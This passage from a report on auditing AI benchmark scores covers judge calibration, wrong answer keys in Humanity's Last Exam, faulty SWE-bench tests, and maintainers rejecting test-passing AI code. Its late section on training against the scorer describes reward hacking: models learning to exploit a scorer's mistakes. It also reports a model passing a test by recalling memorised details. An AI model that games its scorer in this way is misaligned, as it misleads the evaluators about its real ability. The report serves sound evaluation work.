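| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made that model's lead two to three times as large. When both models use the same q0 and q1, the correction divides the difference between their raw scores by J. For Mistral Large, this gives −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. The judge's errors had created this difference, so the division magnified it instead of restoring a real difference that the judge had shrunk, as it is meant to do. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen was better.

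Separate Rogan-Gladen calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 with Mistral Large, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated the lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each tested model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, at +0.3 points, and the judges' J didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still gave −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

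A new version of the same AI system can also cause this problem. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software problems and automated tests check the results. Three judge models read each fix without running it, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results.

Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Li shows that a change in the judge's error rates distorts the corrected score by the resulting shift in the raw score divided by the old J. If a more lenient judge adds 3 points to the raw score and the old J is 0.3, the error is 10 points. Part of the increase Li measured was probably sampling noise, which dividing by J magnifies even if the judge hasn't changed.

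Li also found that, on the same tasks, the judges accepted more of the failed fixes from stronger agents. The pattern appeared again with a different family of coding agents on the same 250 tasks. If it holds more widely, an error rate measured on last year's agent will understate how often the judge accepts mistakes from a stronger one released this year.

Calibrating each model separately is the obvious remedy, but small samples make the result imprecise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a comparison of two conditions in an interactive test. The difference between them was 11.3 points in the automatic scores and 7.0 in the ratings from the study's main rater, a language model. Correcting each condition separately reduced the automatic difference to 3.2, but with only 48 calibration records per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

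Parsers need separate calibration too, because one like ScienceQA's can fail far more often on one model's responses than on another's.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much a judge can help in principle. They considered right-or-wrong scores, a random sample of human labels, and any method that is unbiased and uses only the scores. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

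1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. Even with unlimited judging, 200 human labels could be worth at most 320.

Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can at best double the value of the human labels. This limit applies, for example, when the model's true accuracy is 90% and the judge agrees with the truth 88% of the time, however many responses the judge scores.

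High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels, since some agreement comes from chance. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of responses at random would report the correct average score. But the judge's verdicts would be uncorrelated with the truth, so they would save no labels.

The savings are often well below the theorem's ceiling. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the limit exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings rose when judges gave probabilities instead, but stayed below a factor of two when the tested model was better than the judge.

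A judge may get around the limit if its task is easier than the tested model's, as when checking a solution is easier than finding one. In the probability version of the theorem, the ceiling rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model. Stratified sampling can also help a little. Stronger judges alone don't solve the problem if the models they assess improve at the same rate.

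Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming unlimited judging. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction helps only at middling accuracies:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True accuracies at which the correction helps |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
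| 95% | 6% to 94% |

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They report that none was good enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier. In theory, PPI++ with the best weight is never less precise than human labels alone, because it can give a bad judge's scores no weight.

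Correction can make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate over 100 random splits of the Arena data, using 10% of the data for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because estimating the error rates added more noise than the correction removed. When they raised the calibration share to 40%, correction helped with GPT-4.1 too: the corrected scores gave the correct order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

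Judges help even less in testing whether a new version is better than the old one. In Li's coding tests, with 80 tasks labelled for both versions, adding the judges' verdicts made the interval for the difference only 5% narrower. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is little variation between them for the judge's verdicts to account for. If the judge's errors on the two versions are unrelated, Li's formula gives the gain in effective sample size for the difference as the gain for a single score multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the versions' results. With an r of 0.6, a judge that added 60% to the effective sample for one score would add only 24% for the difference.

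### Planning the number of human reviews

Evaluators can use the same mathematics to decide how many responses people should review. Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The judge scores all N responses, and people then review a random subset. The estimate combines both sets of scores, much as PPI does.

The evaluator starts with n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. The evaluator also needs R², the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores predict. Rearranging Kim's formula gives:

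human reviews = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, the evaluator wants the precision of 200 human reviews, has 2,000 judged responses, and expects an R² of 0.7. The formula gives 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3), or about 65 human reviews. Judging more responses would hardly reduce that number, because it can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for a judge that is no better than the tested model. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved caps R² at 0.5 for such a judge, and at that value the formula gives 105 reviews. For the judge in the running example, with an R² of 0.375, it gives 130.

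If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of response, human reviewers can concentrate on the others. Kim considers two groups of 500 responses, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient plan takes 33 reviews from the group that the judge predicts well and 61 from the other, 94 in all. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second would give the same precision but require about twice as many reviews. The savings are smaller compared with a plan that samples both groups at the same rate. In Kim's examples, they reached 12.9% when the judge was very good on one group and poor on the other, but were only about 2% when the groups were more alike.

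R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can easily overstate it. If an evaluator plans for an R² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

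## What does a well-run spot-check still miss?

Suppose an evaluator draws a large random sample from all the scores, including those for unparseable responses, and the checkers catch every error in it. The resulting error rate shows how often the scorer departed from its answer key or tests. It doesn't show whether the key was right, whether some runs never received a score, or whether the tests measured anything useful. The error rate may also be different for the next model.

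### A wrong answer key

A proofreader who compares a transcription with the page will pass a faithfully copied misprint such as "drs". To find it, someone has to read the sentence for sense or consult another edition. In an evaluation, the equivalent check is to solve the question again without looking at the answer key.

Some careful audits deliberately don't check whether the answer key is correct. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, reports a check of 150 of its 959 questions. Both annotators passed 149 and disagreed about the other one. But they assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so the 99.3% pass rate reflects how well the researchers constructed the questions and does not measure errors in the answer key.

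Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows that a prominent benchmark can contain many wrong answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and almost 1,000 contributors built HLE, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They generally accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. Expert reviewers then checked whether the question followed the guidelines, but didn't have to verify the full solution.

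Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of the remaining 240).

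Several groups have since checked HLE's answers. Its makers had students fully solve two samples of 200 questions and revised the dataset along the way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions.

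| Questions | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole public set (HLE's makers) | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (HLE's makers) | Experts disagreed with the answer | about 18% |
| Text-only biology and chemistry (FutureHouse) | Published research contradicted the answer | 29% |
| 99 physics questions (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*) | The answer was incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

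Part of the difference comes from how the groups handled disagreement. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report that their 18% would become 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which an outside reviewer can't easily look up, so a disputed answer may still be correct.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some of the corrected questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The published score changes imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a correction to the question itself or its answer.

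GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on those corrected questions, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. The ranking of the seven models didn't change, but GPT-5.2's gap to the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used models' answers to help find faults and propose corrections.

An ordinary spot-check of HLE scores would not detect wrong answer keys. The benchmark's instructions tell the judge model not to solve the problem or argue for an answer other than the key's. A human checker who follows the same instructions will agree with the judge even when the key is wrong.

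### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks usually have automated tests instead of an answer key. Li studied judges using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts, partly to remove problems whose tests rejected valid solutions.

Many such tasks remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

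- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it gave that function another name or did without it.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
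- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

A model can pass a faulty test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. The score matched the test results, but it partly measured memory.

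OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

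Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least one task in ten was both broken and passed. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

### Records that nobody can sample

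A sample of pages can't include a page that nobody scanned, so Conway and Bronicki also had coders go through whole HathiTrust volumes. The coders compared the page number visible in each image with the number in the supplier's data, and checked that the text continued from one page to the next.

Reading runs of consecutive pages is a compromise that takes less work. In a study from the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR), a reviewer examined five 20-page sections of each book. In a 400-page book, those sections contain 95 of the roughly 400 places where one page follows another, so a reviewer who checked all 95 would notice a single missing page about a quarter of the time.

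Checking page numbers can also produce false alarms. According to HathiTrust's *Content Quality Issues in the Collection*, misreading page 206 as 205 makes page 206 appear missing. The reader then sees a "Page not available" notice even though the scan is complete.

A file can be intact and still lack pages. HathiTrust vouched for the integrity of the files it received but not for the completeness of the original scanning, according to the report that certified it as a trustworthy repository in 2011, quoted by Free Government Information.

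An evaluation loses records when a server times out or an agent's software crashes before the scorer runs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs end this way and the model succeeds in 665 of the other 950. The reported score is 70%. If all the runs had finished, the score would have been between 66.5% and 71.5%, probably near the lower end if long, difficult tasks crash more often. Checkers could confirm all 950 scores without learning that 50 runs were missing.

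An evaluator can detect missing scores by multiplying the number of models by the number of questions and attempts, then comparing the result with the number of scores. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, three models each produced one solution to each of 79 questions, which matches the reported total of 237. A table of HLE results from the Stanford AIMS Lab covers 19 models and 1,792 of the 2,500 questions, but only 39% of its cells contain results. That is about 13,300 results, whereas testing all 19 models on all 2,500 questions would produce 47,500. Two models' averages in such a table may come from different questions.

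The total number of records can be correct even when one is missing, because a duplicate can make up the count. Matching each score to its question is safer. Hasan and Lwowski's software compared the sequence of correct answers stored with the responses against the benchmark's sequence, and stopped if the two differed.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A scorer can apply a poor criterion perfectly. OCR text from the British Library's newspapers could have respectable character accuracy and still be poor for finding names. Free Government Information also mentions uses that a library may not have planned for, such as turning printed statistical tables into spreadsheets. A proofreader who counts wrong letters can't tell the library whether its text is good enough for any of these uses.

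The people who will use the text can judge how much error is acceptable. Conway and Bronicki define quality in relation to expected uses, and they planned to find out how much error humanities scholars who read digitized books closely and library staff who might replace printed volumes with scans would each accept. HathiTrust also relies on readers to report volumes that don't meet their needs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has applied the same idea to code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the solutions and judged none ready for the project to adopt.

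Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. One didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, while the original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The sample was tiny, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

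A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI.

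The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model's adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores (35 points without it), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some rejections were for style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else. A spot-check of the test results would have found no error in these cases, because the changes had passed the tests.

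The size of the gap is uncertain. With 47 human changes, the 95% Wilson interval for the maintainers' acceptance rate runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

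METR's and OpenAI's results can both be right, though they seem to conflict on one point. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this with 31 failing changes for 27 tasks. Maintainers would have accepted a failing change for only one task. But OpenAI found faults in most of the frequently failed tasks it audited. Even if a test is unfair, a change that fails it may still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. METR's result is also weak evidence, since one task in 27 gives a Wilson interval from about 1% to 18%.

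### An error rate that goes out of date

If a library measures OCR errors and then has its scans processed again, the error rate it measured is for the old text. The new software may fix the old errors and make others. When Google's software started recognizing the long s, for example, it also started misreading some f's.

Evaluation software changes too, sometimes without notice. Hasan and Lwowski found that the parser for MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, searches the whole response for an answer. The parser for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Neither benchmark's paper mentions the change.

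A parser can also become unreliable when only the models change. Whether MMAD's parser took the first or the last letter mattered a lot for a reasoning model, but it had made no difference for the models MMAD's scripts were written for. A spot-check on those older models would have found no problem with either rule.

A test's environment can also change. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* cites an example from OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer. Websites had changed their layout, so the scorer looked for page elements that no longer existed. As a result, it reportedly underestimated performance on Chrome browser tasks by 28%.

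Evaluators need separate checks for changes in the scorer and changes in the models. They can check the scorer by keeping a few hundred responses that people have already graded and running them through every new version of the parser or judge. For each new model, they need a fresh sample of its responses, because its mistakes may be harder to catch, as Li found with stronger coding agents.

### Training against the scorer

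Unlike a printed page, which stays the same whatever software reads it, an AI model can change in response to the software that scores it, because developers train models by rewarding responses that score well. If the scorer wrongly accepts some bad responses, training rewards those too, and they can become more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

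Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the scorer accepts all of those and 2 of the 40 wrong answers. The score is 62%. After training against this scorer, the model answers 65 correctly, and the scorer accepts all of those and 15 of the 35 wrong answers. The score has risen by 18 points, to 80%, while accuracy has risen by 5. Correcting the new score with the old specificity of 95% lowers it only to (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95, or 79%.

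METR warned in 2025 that if automated scores omit part of what people want, improving models on those scores could amplify reward hacking and fail to make the models more useful. The concern also applies to benchmarks that developers don't train on directly but use to choose which version of a model to keep.

In the closest case from digitization, typing companies could have met Michigan's error limit by overusing the "illegible" mark. Michigan could foresee this and write a rule against it, but evaluators may not know in advance which of a scorer's mistakes a model will learn to exploit.

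An additional check is to have people read a random sample of high-scoring responses after training, and to score the model with a measure that wasn't used in training. Even careful readers may miss some errors, because training favours mistakes that the scorer accepts as correct, and these may look right to a person too.

### Do the usual extra checks close the gaps?

Evaluators can supplement a random spot-check by looking closely at suspicious records, having a second scorer grade the same responses, and regrading stored outputs with new scoring software. These checks catch many of the errors described above, but each has limits.

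| Problem | Targeted review | Second independent scorer | Rescoring stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or test | Finds mainly those that make models fail | Helps only if it doesn't use the same key or test | Helps once someone has corrected the key or test |
| Missing records | No help | No help | No help |
| Poor criterion | Helps if reviewers apply a better one | Helps if it applies a better one | Helps once someone has written a better one |
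| Change over time | Helps if repeated for each model | Helps if people investigate disagreements | Shows changes in the scorer, not in new models |
| Training against the scorer | Helps if reviewers read high-scoring responses | Helps until developers train against it too | Helps if the new scorer played no part in training |

Targeted review finds more faults than random sampling for the same amount of work. OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty tasks among the 138 that o3 often failed. If the rest of SWE-bench Verified had no faults, a random sample of 138 tasks would have contained about 23 faulty ones.

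But a review that starts from failures tends to miss the faults that help models pass. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked the answer key only for multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on one exam. If several models had given the same wrong answer as the key, they would have been marked correct and nobody would have rechecked the question.

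OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro also considered successful attempts, but the 445 tasks it didn't flag received no deeper review. The reviewers' verdicts on the flagged tasks suggest that the filter raised few false alarms, but they can't show how many broken tasks it missed. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would provide an estimate.

A second scorer is useful when it can disagree with the first for a good reason. Two judges with the same wrong answer key will agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the key is right. Zhai and colleagues had several models solve each HLE question eight times, then compared the answers with the key. This can expose a wrong key unless the models share its mistake. METR's maintainers also acted as a second scorer, and they exposed the weakness of the tests by applying a different standard. They also rejected a third of the human changes,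 which shows that a second scorer needs checking too.

Rescoring takes little work, and it isolates the effect of the scorer because the responses stay the same. But it doesn't show which score is right, so people still have to read some of the responses. It also works only if the question stays the same. An evaluator who corrects 41 to 42 in the answer key can rescore the stored responses at once, but one who corrects the wording of the question has to run the models again, because the stored responses answer the old version.
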